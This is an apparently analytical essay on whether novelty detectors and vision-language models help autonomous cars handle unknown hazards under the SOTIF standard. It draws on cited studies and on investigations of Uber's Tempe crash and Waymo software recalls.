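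Henriksson and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection as Support for Autonomous Driving Safety Lifecycle*, similarly propose adding novel samples to the training and development loop, which can help developers select or expand the ODD. They also propose using the detector as a runtime alarm and the frequency of novelty as one release criterion.

A detector that is too unreliable for a safety cage may still be useful for selecting data. In data selection, a false alarm wastes an engineer's time but does not make the car brake, and nobody has to respond within seconds.

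The main limit is that engineers do not see the inputs the detector misses. Suppose a fleet records ten million frames, 100 of which show something novel, and the detector misses 25 of those. Engineers could check a random sample of the unflagged frames, but even a sample of 100,000 would contain only about 0.3 missed frames on average. If the detector consistently scores white roofs as familiar, the overturned lorry will not appear in the selected data however long the fleet drives.

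Developers can reduce this problem by also selecting recordings in other ways. Hard braking by a human driver or a disagreement during silent testing could reveal the lorry even if its novelty score is low. These triggers also miss hazards, but not necessarily the same ones as the detector.

Retraining on the selected data can also remove a safeguard. Once the training set contains overturned lorries, the novelty detector may treat them as familiar and stop raising alarms, even if the object detector still can't recognise them. A developer who uses the frequency of novelty as a release criterion could then mistake the drop in alarms for progress. Engineers therefore have to test the object detector on the new cases, as Clause 10 requires.

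### The first vehicle to meet the hazard

Supporters of runtime alarms reply that discovery can come too late for the first vehicle to meet a hazard. Li, Shao and Wang (2023) list five SOTIF-related crashes between 2016 and 2023. In May 2016, a driver died after the car hit a white truck, and in March 2018, a car killed a woman crossing the road. Engineers could study both scenarios afterwards, but only an immediate response could have helped the people involved. Four of the five crashes were with a street sweeper, a truck or a fire engine, which suggests that knowing about one such collision does not protect every car from the next.

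*A Sensor-Centric Survey of Autonomous Driving* (2026) relies on out-of-distribution detection to monitor SOTIF while the car drives. Discovery before release can also protect the first customer, but only from the hazards that developers find.

The effect of the delay depends on how often the same hazard recurs. Imagine a fleet that drives 100 million kilometres a year for ten years and would have 100 hazardous encounters without any protection. In the first case, they all come from one hazard that occurs once every ten million kilometres. In the second, they come from a thousand hazards that each occur once every ten billion kilometres. Suppose engineers notice every hazard the first time a car encounters it and install a perfect fix six months later, and an alarm always stops the car safely when it sounds. The table shows the expected number of hazardous encounters that remain.

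| Protection | One common hazard | A thousand rare hazards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixes only | 6 | 96 |
| Alarm that misses 60% | 60 | 60 |
| Alarm that misses 5% | 5 | 5 |
| Fixes and the alarm that misses 5% | 0.3 | 4.8 |

Fixes do about as well as the very good alarm against the common hazard, and ten times better than the poor one. They achieve almost nothing against the rare hazards, less than even the poor alarm, because the fleet seldom meets the same rare hazard twice.

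Supporters of discovery can object that nobody knows an alarm's miss rate for hazards that nobody has identified. They can also object to the assumption that each fix covers only one hazard. If engineers describe triggering conditions broadly enough for each fix to cover a hundred of the thousand rare hazards, ten fixes are enough, and hazardous encounters with fixes alone fall from 96 to about 15.

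## The view that vision-language models shrink the unknown

Some researchers hope that vision-language models (VLMs) will let a perception system recognise almost anything that could lie on a road. Developers train these models on pictures and text together, mostly from the web. Driving datasets may contain no mattresses or escaped horses, but the web has plenty of captioned pictures of both. *2COOOL* (2025), a description of a workshop on road hazards outside the usual labels, suggests that a VLM might identify an unusual object even if nobody had labelled that kind of object in driving data.

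A conventional object detector can label objects only with the classes it was trained on. An open-vocabulary model takes text descriptions at run time, so a developer can add a class such as "mattress" by typing its name. In *Can We Challenge Open-Vocabulary Object Detectors with Generated Content in Street Scenes?*, Mütze, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) tested detectors on 179 street pictures, each with one labelled obstacle, such as a toy on the road. Grounding DINO, an open-vocabulary detector, found 154 of the obstacles when prompted with the single word "object", while Faster R-CNN, a conventional detector, found 37.

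Web training also seems to help a system judge what an unfamiliar object means for the car. In *VOLA*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a small network that uses the internal features of a VLM, Qwen3.5, to rate every pixel for how suitable it is to drive on and how serious it would be to hit. All 3,752 training frames came from a simulator and contained none of the unusual objects in the tests. On real pictures, VOLA gave the correct top severity rating to 77.5 per cent of the pixels showing animals and other unprotected road users. The best of four conventional networks trained on the same labels reached 69.6 per cent, and Mask2Former, one of the strongest on familiar scenes, reached 20.4 per cent.

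This is the kind of generalisation needed to handle many rare hazards, because the system could respond to the horse without anyone having identified it as a hazard beforehand.

### How the model chooses a label

Many of these systems build on CLIP, which learned from 400 million pairs of images and text from the internet, according to *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026). CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a phrase into an embedding of the same length. Training moves each picture's embedding towards that of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so the embedding of a mattress picture ends up close to that of the phrase "a mattress".

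Labelling part of a camera image then takes four steps:

1. The text encoder turns the developers' N queries into text embeddings t_1 to t_N.
2. The image encoder turns the image region into an image embedding v.
3. The system computes the cosine similarity between v and each text embedding, c_k = (v · t_k) / (|v| |t_k|). This is 1 if the two embeddings point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.
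4. The softmax function turns the values c_k/τ into probabilities, just as it does with a conventional classifier's logits, and the system outputs the query with the highest probability.

The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies the differences between similarities, which tend to lie close together. The example below uses τ = 0.01 and invented similarities. A grey mattress lies flat in the car's lane, and the developers have written three queries, none of which mentions mattresses. The last column shows what happens if they add a fourth query.

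| Query | Cosine similarity | Probability with three queries | Probability with four queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| "an empty road" | 0.22 | 99.1% | 0.1% |
| "a lorry" | 0.17 | 0.7% | under 0.1% |
| "a pedestrian" | 0.16 | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| "a mattress" | 0.29 | not on the list | 99.9% |

With three queries, the system assigns a probability of 99.1 per cent to the road being empty. A similarity of 0.22 is a poor match, but softmax depends only on the differences between similarities, and the other two queries match even worse. With a fourth query that names the mattress, the system gets the answer right, although the picture and its embedding are unchanged. The model could therefore already distinguish a mattress from a road before the developers gave it the word.

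### The finite query list

Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues (2024) argue in *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* that the query list brings back the closed set of classes that open-vocabulary models appeared to remove. A VLM may have learned about almost everything, but it is still limited by its queries, just as a conventional network is limited by the classes in its training set.

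Six VLM classifiers each labelled 50,000 ImageNet images twice, first with all 1,000 class names as queries and then with the correct name removed, so that every answer in the second round was wrong. A good confidence score would be low for those wrong answers. But at a threshold that kept 95 per cent of the correct answers from the first round, only 46 to 58 per cent of all accepted answers were correct. The published counts imply that this threshold accepted between 53 and 69 per cent of the wrong answers in the second round. A threshold strict enough to make 95 per cent of accepted answers correct discarded at least 88 per cent of the correct answers.

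Miller and colleagues also tried rejecting answers whose raw cosine similarity is low, as a developer might in the mattress example. For all five classifiers on which they could compare the two scores, raw similarity separated listed from unlisted images less well than softmax did.

Seven open-vocabulary object detectors had similar trouble on 4,952 everyday pictures from the COCO dataset. With the correct names removed, they produced between 23 and 300 wrong detections per picture. Many of these had low confidence, but so did many correct detections. At a threshold that kept 95 per cent of the correct detections, at most 22 per cent of all the detections it kept were correct.

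Some of the ImageNet errors would be harmless on a road. ImageNet includes more than a hundred breeds of dog, and a car should brake for a beagle even if the model labels it a foxhound. Errors are dangerous when an obstacle resembles something harmless on the list, as the mattress resembles an empty road. Developers who have never thought of mattresses will not write a query for them, so the list has the same limitation as a test set of known unknowns.

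### Ways around the list

One remedy is a prompt broad enough to cover things nobody has thought of. *VLA-R* (2025) reports that a robot given the prompt "obstacle" generalised to stone structures, bricks and stump-like shapes it had not been explicitly trained on. Mütze and colleagues measured how well such prompts work on their 179 street pictures. The table shows how many obstacles each detector missed, with the number of detections that matched no labelled obstacle in brackets.

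| Query | Grounding DINO | OmDet | MDETR | YOLO-World |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "object" | 25 (1,888) | 27 (368) | 38 (812) | 157 (0) |
| "object on the street" | 17 (2,033) | 53 (393) | 18 (835) | 46 (197) |
| "obstacle on the street" | 61 (1,562) | 25 (794) | 75 (582) | 170 (1) |
| "something on the street" | 79 (2,400) | 140 (214) | 59 (428) | 139 (71) |

Generic queries find things that nobody listed, but the results depend heavily on the wording. Of these four queries, "obstacle on the street" works best for OmDet and worst for YOLO-World, which misses 95 per cent of the obstacles with it. The low miss counts also come with many other detections, more than ten per picture for Grounding DINO. Not all of these are errors, since a parked car is an object and some real obstacles had no label. But a car cannot brake for every object in view, so something else would have to decide which ones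 matter.

Mütze and colleagues also used an image generator to place random objects at different points on the same road. Whether Grounding DINO found an object depended more on its position than on what it was. Even when all the objects were robots, the detector consistently missed those in some parts of the image. These blind spots varied with the scene, the prompt and the detector, and a wider vocabulary would not remove them.

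Developers can also add *negative* labels, words for things outside the known classes, and have the system raise an alarm when one of them fits the image best. A negative label does not have to be exactly right. If the list in the mattress example included "a sofa" with a similarity of 0.26, that label would take 98 per cent of the probability from "an empty road", and the system would raise an alarm even if nobody had thought of mattresses.

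Choosing the words is difficult. Miller and colleagues tried random strings of letters. For one classifier, ImageBind, adding 2,500 of them cut the wrong answers on unlisted images from 50,000 to 22,872, but accuracy on listed images fell from 76.8 to 68.4 per cent. A more careful method, NegLabel, picks the words in a large lexicon that are least similar to the known classes. *NegRefine* (2025) explains that this can still cause false alarms because CLIP tends to score specific labels above general ones. If "lorry" is a known class and "cement mixer" is among the negatives, an ordinary cement mixer looks novel.

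*TINS* (2026) learns its negative concepts at test time instead of relying only on words chosen in advance. Either way, the negatives only approximate the real unknowns, and the detector raises an alarm only if one of them fits the input better than every known class. In *A Benchmark and Evaluation for Real-World Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Vision-Language Models*, Noda, Miyai and colleagues (2025) found that recent CLIP-based detectors struggled to varying degrees on three harder benchmarks and that none was consistently the best.

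Miller and colleagues added related classes to ImageNet's 1,000, a step towards a list of every noun in the language, which in theory would leave nothing out. Each new name was another possible wrong answer, and as the list grew, the classifiers became less accurate and worse at separating images of listed classes from images of unlisted ones.

In free captioning, the model describes what is in the picture without being given a list. *Towards a Multi-Agent Vision-Language System for Zero-Shot Novel Hazardous Object Detection* (Shriram, Perisetla and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for dashcam videos. For a ten-second clip, one VLM describes the hazards in each of 25 frames, and another lists the objects on the road 20 times. A language model ranks the hazards, picks the best object list and keeps only what appears in both. CLIP then matches the resulting phrases to regions of the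 image.

Comparing the two lists removes hazards that one model invented, but it also removes real ones that only one model mentioned. The system again ends by choosing from a finite list, although the models wrote this one themselves. It also ignores image regions less than 175 pixels wide or high, to avoid unreliable matches. Suppose the motorway car has a camera 1,920 pixels wide with a 60-degree field of view. The roof of the overturned lorry, about 2.5 metres high with the lorry on its side, would not reach 175 pixels until the car was 24 metres away, but the car needs 78 metres to stop. The researchers designed the system to describe recordings, not to brake, but a version for driving would have to handle much smaller image regions.

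Yan and Elger (2026), in *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving*, use a conventional segmentation network to find unknown objects and a VLM only to filter out false alarms. The network outlines the road, and the system looks for gaps in it that might be anomalies. A mattress can leave a gap whether or not anyone has listed it. The VLM, CLIP, then filters the gaps, mainly by comparing them with descriptions of known classes. The method had the highest average precision on one of the Fishyscapes tests.

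### Recognised, identified or handled safely

The claim that a VLM shrinks the unknown can mean that the model recognises more objects, that the developers have identified more scenarios, or that the vehicle behaves safely in more of them. In ISO 21448, a scenario becomes known only when the developers identify it. The table applies this to the overturned lorry.

| The model labels the lorry correctly | The developers have identified the scenario | The car brakes in time | Area |
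|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Yes | No | No | 3 |
| No | Yes | No | 2 |
| No | Yes | Yes, because its radar registers the lorry | 1 |

A vision-language model's label changes a scenario's area only if it changes what the car does or what an engineer learns. Like an alarm, a better model may move scenarios from Area 3 (unknown unsafe) to Area 4 (unknown safe).

A correct label may also fail to change the car's behaviour. The *VOLA* paper points out that a planner needs information on whether the car can enter a region and how bad a collision there would be. Engineers have usually specified this for cars and pedestrians, but not for every object that might fall off a lorry. If the perception software reports "mattress" and the planner has no rule for mattresses, the car may keep going. VOLA therefore predicts ratings instead of object names.

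A test can also show that a model recognizes a situation without showing that anything unknown has become known. Loukas, Bassir and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Vehicles*, collected twelve situations in which automated vehicles had failed, including one in which a vehicle mistook the unlit traffic lights on the back of a maintenance truck for working signals. They wrote queries for those situations, such as "maintenance truck carrying portable traffic lights", and gave them to an open-vocabulary detector. They could write that query only because the failure had already happened and somebody had reported it.

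VLMs can also help developers identify scenarios, for example by suggesting hazards to simulate or describing recorded ones. A scenario that developers identify this way stays known even if the car uses a different model.

### Training data that outsiders cannot inspect

To judge whether an input is out-of-distribution, engineers need to know what the training data contain. They can look through the images in Cityscapes, but they cannot inspect the training data of most leading VLMs because developers release only the model's weights or nothing at all. *OODBench* (Lin, Bai and colleagues, 2026) concludes that novelty can no longer be workably defined as belonging to an unseen category, since nobody outside the company can check whether the category was unseen.

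Web training also makes it less likely that a scene outside a car's ODD will be new to the model. Pictures from around the world may include signs like the Chinese one in Hodge and colleagues' example, so a novelty score based on the features of a model trained on them could stay low even when a European car is outside its ODD.

Lin and colleagues propose a different definition, based on how weakly a model connects an object to its name. The connection can be weak when the object is incidental to the scene or has an unusual form, such as an overturned lorry. They used two models, CLIP and BLIP-2, to find objects that scored poorly against their own names in ordinary pictures from four datasets, including the driving datasets nuScenes and Cityscapes. They then asked ten VLMs whether each object was in the picture. Most of the VLMs were 20 to 30 percentage points less accurate on objects that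 both CLIP and BLIP-2 had flagged than on ordinary ones.

Some drop was likely because the researchers chose pictures that were hard for two similar models. But the objects belonged to common categories, and several VLMs missed far more of them than usual. So a model may have learned the word "lorry" from millions of captions and still overlook a particular lorry.

In *What Remains OOD?*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2026) define novelty separately for each model. A picture is out-of-distribution for a model if its similarity to the correct phrase falls below a threshold, which they set using 2,000 ordinary pictures. They tested 37 CLIP-style models on 560 concepts, some involving unusual viewpoints or surroundings. On the harder of two picture sets, every model recognised less than 60 per cent. The average rose from 22.8 per cent for models released in 2021 to 52.4 per cent for those from 2025,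 but fell in 2023. An assessor could apply this definition without access to the training data, but only to concepts already on the test list.

Secret training data also make high benchmark scores harder to interpret. The 100 pictures in RoadAnomaly21 came from the web, as did much of the material used to train VLMs. A model that recognizes an escaped horse in one of these pictures may have generalized from other pictures of horses, as supporters promise, or it may have been trained on that very picture and its caption. In the second case, its score partly reflects memory and may not carry over to other horses, but the score would look the same either way. For example, VOLA's test objects were new to its simulator training, but the underlying Qwen model may already have been trained on the same pictures.

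One way to check for earlier exposure is to test the model on pictures created after it was trained. The generated objects in Mütze and colleagues' experiment meet this condition, although the streets around them came from an existing dataset. With the prompt "object", Grounding DINO's area under the precision-recall curve was 0.65 on the real obstacles and 0.66 on the generated ones, so memory probably does not explain its result. YOLO-World's score with its best prompt fell from 0.59 to 0.29, which could be a sign of earlier exposure, but generated objects can also look unrealistic.

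### Tests on rare road hazards

In *On the Potential of Open-Vocabulary Models for Object Detection*, Ilyas, Freeman and Rottmann (2024) tested four detectors on unusual street objects and judged them promising but "far from perfect". The best average precision was 48.3 per cent on RoadObstacle21 and 21.2 per cent on RoadAnomaly21. Later tests have gone beyond detection to assess how well models judge the danger.

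*BD-HazardVLM* (Al Maruf, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open VLMs on 500 road scenes from Bangladesh, with hazards such as waterlogged roads, roadside markets and unpredictable auto-rickshaws. The models were right about whether a hazard was present in 88 to 89 per cent of the pictures, but a program that always answered "yes" would have done as well, because 89 per cent of the pictures contained a hazard. The models chose the right hazard category from twelve in less than 40 per cent of cases. The model with the best overall score for severity recognised none of the 58 most severe hazards.

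Only one of four student annotators labelled each picture before two reviewers checked it, and judgements of severity are partly subjective. The models' yes-or-no answers still have a more basic problem, because a warning that is almost always on cannot be used to decide when a car should brake.

Image quality also matters. *Task-Aligned Stability Analysis of Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving Hazard Detection* (Richards, 2026) used CLIP to compare 2,000 road pictures with hazardous descriptions, such as "road debris on the street", and harmless ones, such as "a clear lane ahead". Richards classified each picture as hazardous or harmless according to which kind of description matched it best, then degraded the pictures and counted how often the classification changed.

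| Change to the picture | Hazard to no hazard | No hazard to hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 20.1% | 4.2% |
| Gaussian blur | 13.5% | 2.7% |
| Low light | 12.0% | 3.4% |
| Fog | 5.1% | 5.8% |
| Part of the picture covered | 2.5% | 15.3% |

The percentages are shares of all pictures, averaged over five levels of degradation. They measure changed verdicts, not errors, since some original verdicts may have been wrong. Still, blur and darkness mostly changed verdicts from hazard to no hazard, and a car is likely to meet both when driving fast at night.

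Larger models have also had difficulties. In *How Well Do Vision-Language Models Understand Sequential Driving Scenes?* (2026), the best model, Qwen-VL-Max, answered 57 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 62.5 per cent for humans. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined to answer more than 90 per cent of the time, so the researchers left it out. Stronger models are now available and may do better, but a developer would still have to test for refusals, because the car must act even when it receives no answer.

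VOLA's results suggest that training for the task can matter more than the VLM. Existing VLM-based systems, prompted with descriptions of each rating but given no further training, marked between 1 and 69 per cent of the pixels of unusual objects in real pictures as unsuitable to drive on. VOLA marked 98.6 per cent, but the four conventional networks trained on the same simulator labels marked between 97.8 and 99.4 per cent. The VLM did help VOLA judge how serious a collision would be.

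A car can use only models that respond quickly enough. *Vision and Language* (2026) warns that language models can be too slow or expensive to run as often as a real-time planner. *From Cloud to Edge* (2026) says that nearly all strong VLM results rely on very large or cloud-hosted models, whereas vehicles need models that run locally with predictable delays. A car at 110 km/h travels 61 metres during a two-second wait for an answer. Shriram and colleagues' system makes 45 VLM queries for each ten-second clip before its final checks.

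VOLA saves time by reading the model's features in a single pass, without generating text. Loukas and colleagues describe another design, in which a fast classifier compares each scene with recorded observations and passes it to a slower language model only if it classifies the scene as anomalous. The fast classifier is itself a novelty detector, so if it classifies the overturned lorry as familiar, the language model never receives the scene.

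## Are the dangerous unknowns novel to the detector?

A novelty detector measures how unfamiliar a scene looks, but its users want to know whether the scene is dangerous. A good detector will catch most unknown hazards if most of them look unfamiliar, but even a perfect one will miss any that look ordinary.

The table sorts encounters by how the input looks to the detector and how the car behaves.

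| | The car behaves safely | The car behaves hazardously |
|---|---|---|
| The input is novel | A lorry covered in a giant photograph of a beach drives in the next lane, and the car passes it normally | A lorry lies on its side with its white roof facing the car, and the car does not brake |
| The input is familiar | An upright lorry stands in the lane, and the car brakes | A pedestrian stands at the kerb, the software predicts that they will wait, and they step out |

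The detector helps only with the overturned lorry. It makes the car brake needlessly for the beach photograph, and it raises no alarm for the pedestrian, who looks like thousands of others in the training images.

An unknown hazardous scenario can be in either row, because "unknown" refers to the developers' knowledge and not to the detector's training data. Let v be the share of unknown hazardous encounters that are novel to the detector. A perfect novelty detector, which flags every novel input and no familiar one, has a miss rate of 1 − v. If v is 90 per cent, it misses 10 per cent, which just meets the acceptance criterion in the earlier fleet example. If v is 60 per cent, it misses 40 per cent, and better novelty detection cannot reduce that figure. A real detector also flags some familiar hazards by accident, but probably at a rate not much higher than its false alarm rate on other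 familiar scenes.

### Familiar inputs that still cause failures

In the nested regions that Hodge and colleagues describe, a model can fail inside the ODD either where training data are sparse, as with the rare European traffic sign, or where its coverage has holes.

A detector has a reasonable chance of flagging the rare sign, because few training images resemble it. A hole is harder to detect, because the training set may contain hundreds of pictures of a sign that the model never learned. A detector that compares new pictures with the training data will find close matches for this sign and raise no alarm.

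Hodge and colleagues classify both regions as out-of-distribution relative to the model, even though both lie inside the ODD. Under this definition, "out-of-distribution" comes close to meaning "anything the model handles badly", which distance from the training data does not measure. They note that a wrapper, a detector that runs as a separate algorithm, can be built to find familiar inputs that lead to wrong outputs. But its developers have to explicitly design it for that.

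A new kind of object can also share its texture or shape with a familiar one. Hodge and colleagues use the term "feature gap" for this, because two things can differ greatly in meaning but hardly at all in the features an algorithm has learned. The white roof and a bright sky may be an example.

They also criticise researchers who judge how safely a detector will operate by its recall or accuracy, and so treat "out-of-distribution" as if it meant "unsafe". A component that works correctly 99 per cent of the time can still cause serious hazards in the remaining 1 per cent, and a system can handle many unfamiliar inputs safely. In one of their examples, a robot learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task, so the robot should work normally under a black ceiling, but a neural network often becomes highly uncertain there. They therefore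 want detectors that ignore novelty irrelevant to the task.

Novelty that turns out to be harmless still matters, because developers base a safety case on an intended domain and their evidence does not cover inputs from outside it. The robot may be safe under the black ceiling, but nobody has shown that it is.

### An experiment with a perfect detector

Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested how much safety a perfect novelty detector would provide. They could simulate one because they knew which images came from the familiar dataset and which did not.

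The experiments used three familiar datasets: CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contain small pictures of everyday things, and SVHN, which contains pictures of house numbers. Each familiar dataset was paired with nine out-of-distribution sets. Three showed classes the network had never learned, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks. Testing these 27 pairs with two network designs, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 combinations.

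For each combination, the simulated detector flagged every out-of-distribution image and accepted every familiar one. The researchers then calculated the detector's recall (the share of the network's errors that it flagged) and precision (the share of flagged images that the network got wrong).

On novel classes, precision was always 1, because a network cannot classify an image correctly when the right class is not among its options. But median recall over the 18 combinations was below 0.93. In most cases, more than 7 per cent of the network's errors were on familiar images, which a perfect novelty detector accepts. Recall was even lower for altered images and attacks. Precision also dropped considerably, because the network classified many of those images correctly.

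In the brightness example, a ResNet classified 93.7 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, but 55.2 per cent after the researchers tripled the brightness. Suppose a test contains 10,000 images of each kind. The network makes 630 errors on the ordinary images and 4,480 on the bright ones. A perfect novelty detector flags all the bright images and none of the ordinary ones, so it catches 88 per cent of the errors, but 55 per cent of the answers it rejects are correct.

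The recall of 0.93 also depends on how many images from novel classes the test contains. The next table varies that number while keeping the 10,000 ordinary images and their 630 errors fixed. The network gets all the images from novel classes wrong.

| Novel images in the test | Errors on novel images | Errors on familiar images | Share of errors that a perfect novelty detector catches |
|---|---|---|---|
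| 10,000 | 10,000 | 630 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 630 | 61% |
| 100 | 100 | 630 | 14% |
| 1 | 1 | 630 | 0.2% |

Novelty is rare on real roads, so a vehicle's situation is probably closer to the bottom of the table than to the top. If so, the conditions in the experiment were more favorable to novelty detection than those on real roads.

In another respect, the experiment may underestimate novelty detection, because a perfect novelty detector could catch a much higher share of *dangerous* errors than the table suggests. Most errors on familiar images are harmless in driving. The object detector may recognise the pedestrian in the next frame, or it may confuse a van with a lorry, and the car brakes the same way for both. Errors on novel objects may last longer, because the network has never learned the right answer. The experiment cannot settle how much higher the share would be, because it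 used small pictures and no driving task.

### Testing monitors on errors instead

Guérin and colleagues propose a different target, out-of-model-scope detection. A model's scope is the set of inputs for which its output is correct, and a perfect monitor rejects all other inputs. Engineers can evaluate an existing detector against this target without changing it, by counting how many wrong predictions it rejects instead of how many unfamiliar images.

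One advantage is that "wrong" is easier to define than "unfamiliar". Brightening the CIFAR-10 images in steps reduced the network's accuracy from 93.7 per cent to 80.4, 55.2 and finally 37.9. The correct labels are enough to count the errors at each step, whereas nobody can say at which step the images stopped belonging to the training distribution.

The choice of target also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors on all 54 combinations. For the five that need a threshold, they used the threshold that gave the best F1. The sixth, Outside-the-Box, clearly had the highest recall when the target was errors, but not when it was novelty. An engineer who chose a monitor by its novelty results could therefore reject the one that catches the most errors.

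The new target also suggested an easy improvement, which is to leave misclassified training images out of the examples of safe inputs given to a monitor. Engineers normally include them. The ResNet misclassified 127 of its 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and leaving these out raised the average recall of a simple Outside-the-Box monitor from 0.75 to 0.77, while its precision stayed at about 0.68.

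Dang and colleagues adopted the error target in their 2024 study of thresholds, and Ferreira and colleagues recommended it in 2025, but both papers share authors with the 2022 paper. Henriksson and colleagues' 2023 experiment on rejecting doubtful pixels provides more independent support, since it also counted incorrect predictions.

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, support part of the criticism but draw a different conclusion. They argue that common detectors do not measure novelty. Softmax and energy scores measure whether a network is unsure which of its labels to choose, and distance scores measure whether its internal features are unusual. An unfamiliar input may cause neither uncertainty nor unusual features.

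In one experiment, a network trained to recognise only aeroplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. Its training had not required it to learn the difference between dogs and cats, so the two had almost the same features. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Scores based on logits also did badly on larger networks. Across 14 models trained on ImageNet, these scores accepted on average more than 60 per cent of out-of-distribution images at thresholds that accepted 95 per cent of familiar ones.

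Better detectors cannot fully solve this if they rely on the same features. Li and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the features of both familiar and novel images, which gave it information that no real detector has. Even with features from the largest network they tried, which was trained on internet-scale data, the classifier's AUROC on a difficult test was more than 5 percentage points below perfect.

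In the same paper, Li and colleagues report that networks are often uncertain about ImageNet pictures that show several objects, where more than one label could be right. Uncertainty scores struggle to tell these pictures from novel ones, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Li and colleagues count an alarm on such a picture as a mistake because the picture is familiar, but under Guérin and colleagues' target, the alarm would be correct whenever the network had chosen a wrong label. A score that detects novelty poorly may therefore be more useful for detecting errors than its novelty results suggest.

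Li and colleagues want developers to decide whether a model should cope with a change or report it, and they do not recommend detecting errors instead of novelty. Coping is often better for a noisy camera image, and training a model to be uncertain about unusual inputs can interfere with that. In one of their experiments, such training reduced accuracy on altered images by more than 10 per cent. Where developers do want to detect novelty, Li and colleagues call for methods that estimate the probability that an input came from a different distribution.

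The error target also has weaknesses. It applies to one model, so developers have to repeat the test when they retrain the network. The errors come from a labelled test set that somebody chose, and the monitor, like a novelty detector, may do worse on unknown hazards. The network can also be right by luck. If it has never learned about boats but happens to label one "lorry", the car brakes, and an error test counts an alarm as needless. An assessor might still prefer a car that slows down when the network's training gives no reason to trust its answer.

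Finally, a car can recognise everything around it and still drive dangerously, so perception errors and hazardous behaviour are distinct. Investigation and recall documents for real vehicles include both perception errors and dangerous driving after correct perception.

### The pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software repeatedly changed its classification of her.

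| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
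| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's lane |

The software labelled unknown objects "other", treated them as stationary, and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of the woman's earlier positions, so it could not use her movement across the road to predict her path. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and the NTSB found that the design did not account for jaywalking.

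The place was familiar. Uber's test fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company allowed testing at night. The combination of a person and a bicycle seen from the side was probably new to the classifier, but this is an inference because the report does not describe the training data. The new element for the prediction software was a pedestrian crossing the road where the developers had not allowed for one. ISO 21448, published later, calls this an insufficiency of specification.

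A novelty alarm could have helped here, and the "other" label was a crude form of one. When the label first appeared, the car was about 100 metres from the point of impact, judging by its recorded speed and position. Braking within Uber's own limits would have stopped the car in about 42 metres. The system had information that something unfamiliar was ahead but lacked a safe response to it.

Such an alarm might not have been usable, because a car that braked for every object it could not classify might brake constantly. Uber had programmed a one-second delay before emergency braking because it was worried about false alarms.

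More conventional measures might also have prevented the crash. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted it with automatic emergency braking, but this was switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement, assuming ideal sensors. The braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Uber said its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than four seconds before impact (Fortune, 2019). One revision was to keep an object's tracking history when its label changes.

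This hazard was also probably known. The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also criticised Uber for not adequately managing the "anticipated" risk of the system's limitations. A hazard the developers had anticipated belongs in Area 2, not Area 3.

### Gates and chains

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, recalled the software of 1,212 vehicles in May 2025 because some had hit chains, gates and similar barriers. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, mentions 16 such collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none of which injured anyone.

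The report attributes the collisions to either how the system detected the object or how it responded to the detection, and the cause field is marked "not reported". It is therefore impossible to tell whether the barriers were novel to any component and, if so, which one.

If the system failed to detect the barriers, a novelty alarm might have prevented some of the collisions. A chain across an entrance covers very few pixels, so it would hardly change a score for the whole image, but a detector that scores each pixel might respond to it. A closed gate is much larger, but it may look very like the fences and railings along ordinary streets. Only its position across the road would then be unusual, and a detector that ignores position could miss that. If instead the system detected the barriers but misjudged whether it could drive on, an alarm for unfamiliar images would have helped only by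 chance. All of this is inference from a single sentence in the report.

Waymo had internally identified collisions with such barriers as an area for improvement before NHTSA opened its investigation in May 2024, and the company was working on software updates. At least some of the later collisions therefore involved a hazard that the developers already knew about but had not finished fixing, so no alarm was needed to reveal it.

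### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers generally must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, some Waymo vehicles stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on too early. Waymo recalled the software of 3,067 vehicles that December.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo had designed its cars to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes determined that it was obstructing the bus and moved on. The feature for avoiding obstruction had existed for some time before the release without causing this behaviour.

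The car had recognised enough of the situation to yield, and the error came afterwards, in prediction and planning, so the bus need not have looked unusual. The new element was a combination of two pieces of Waymo's own software, which a detector trained on camera images does not monitor.

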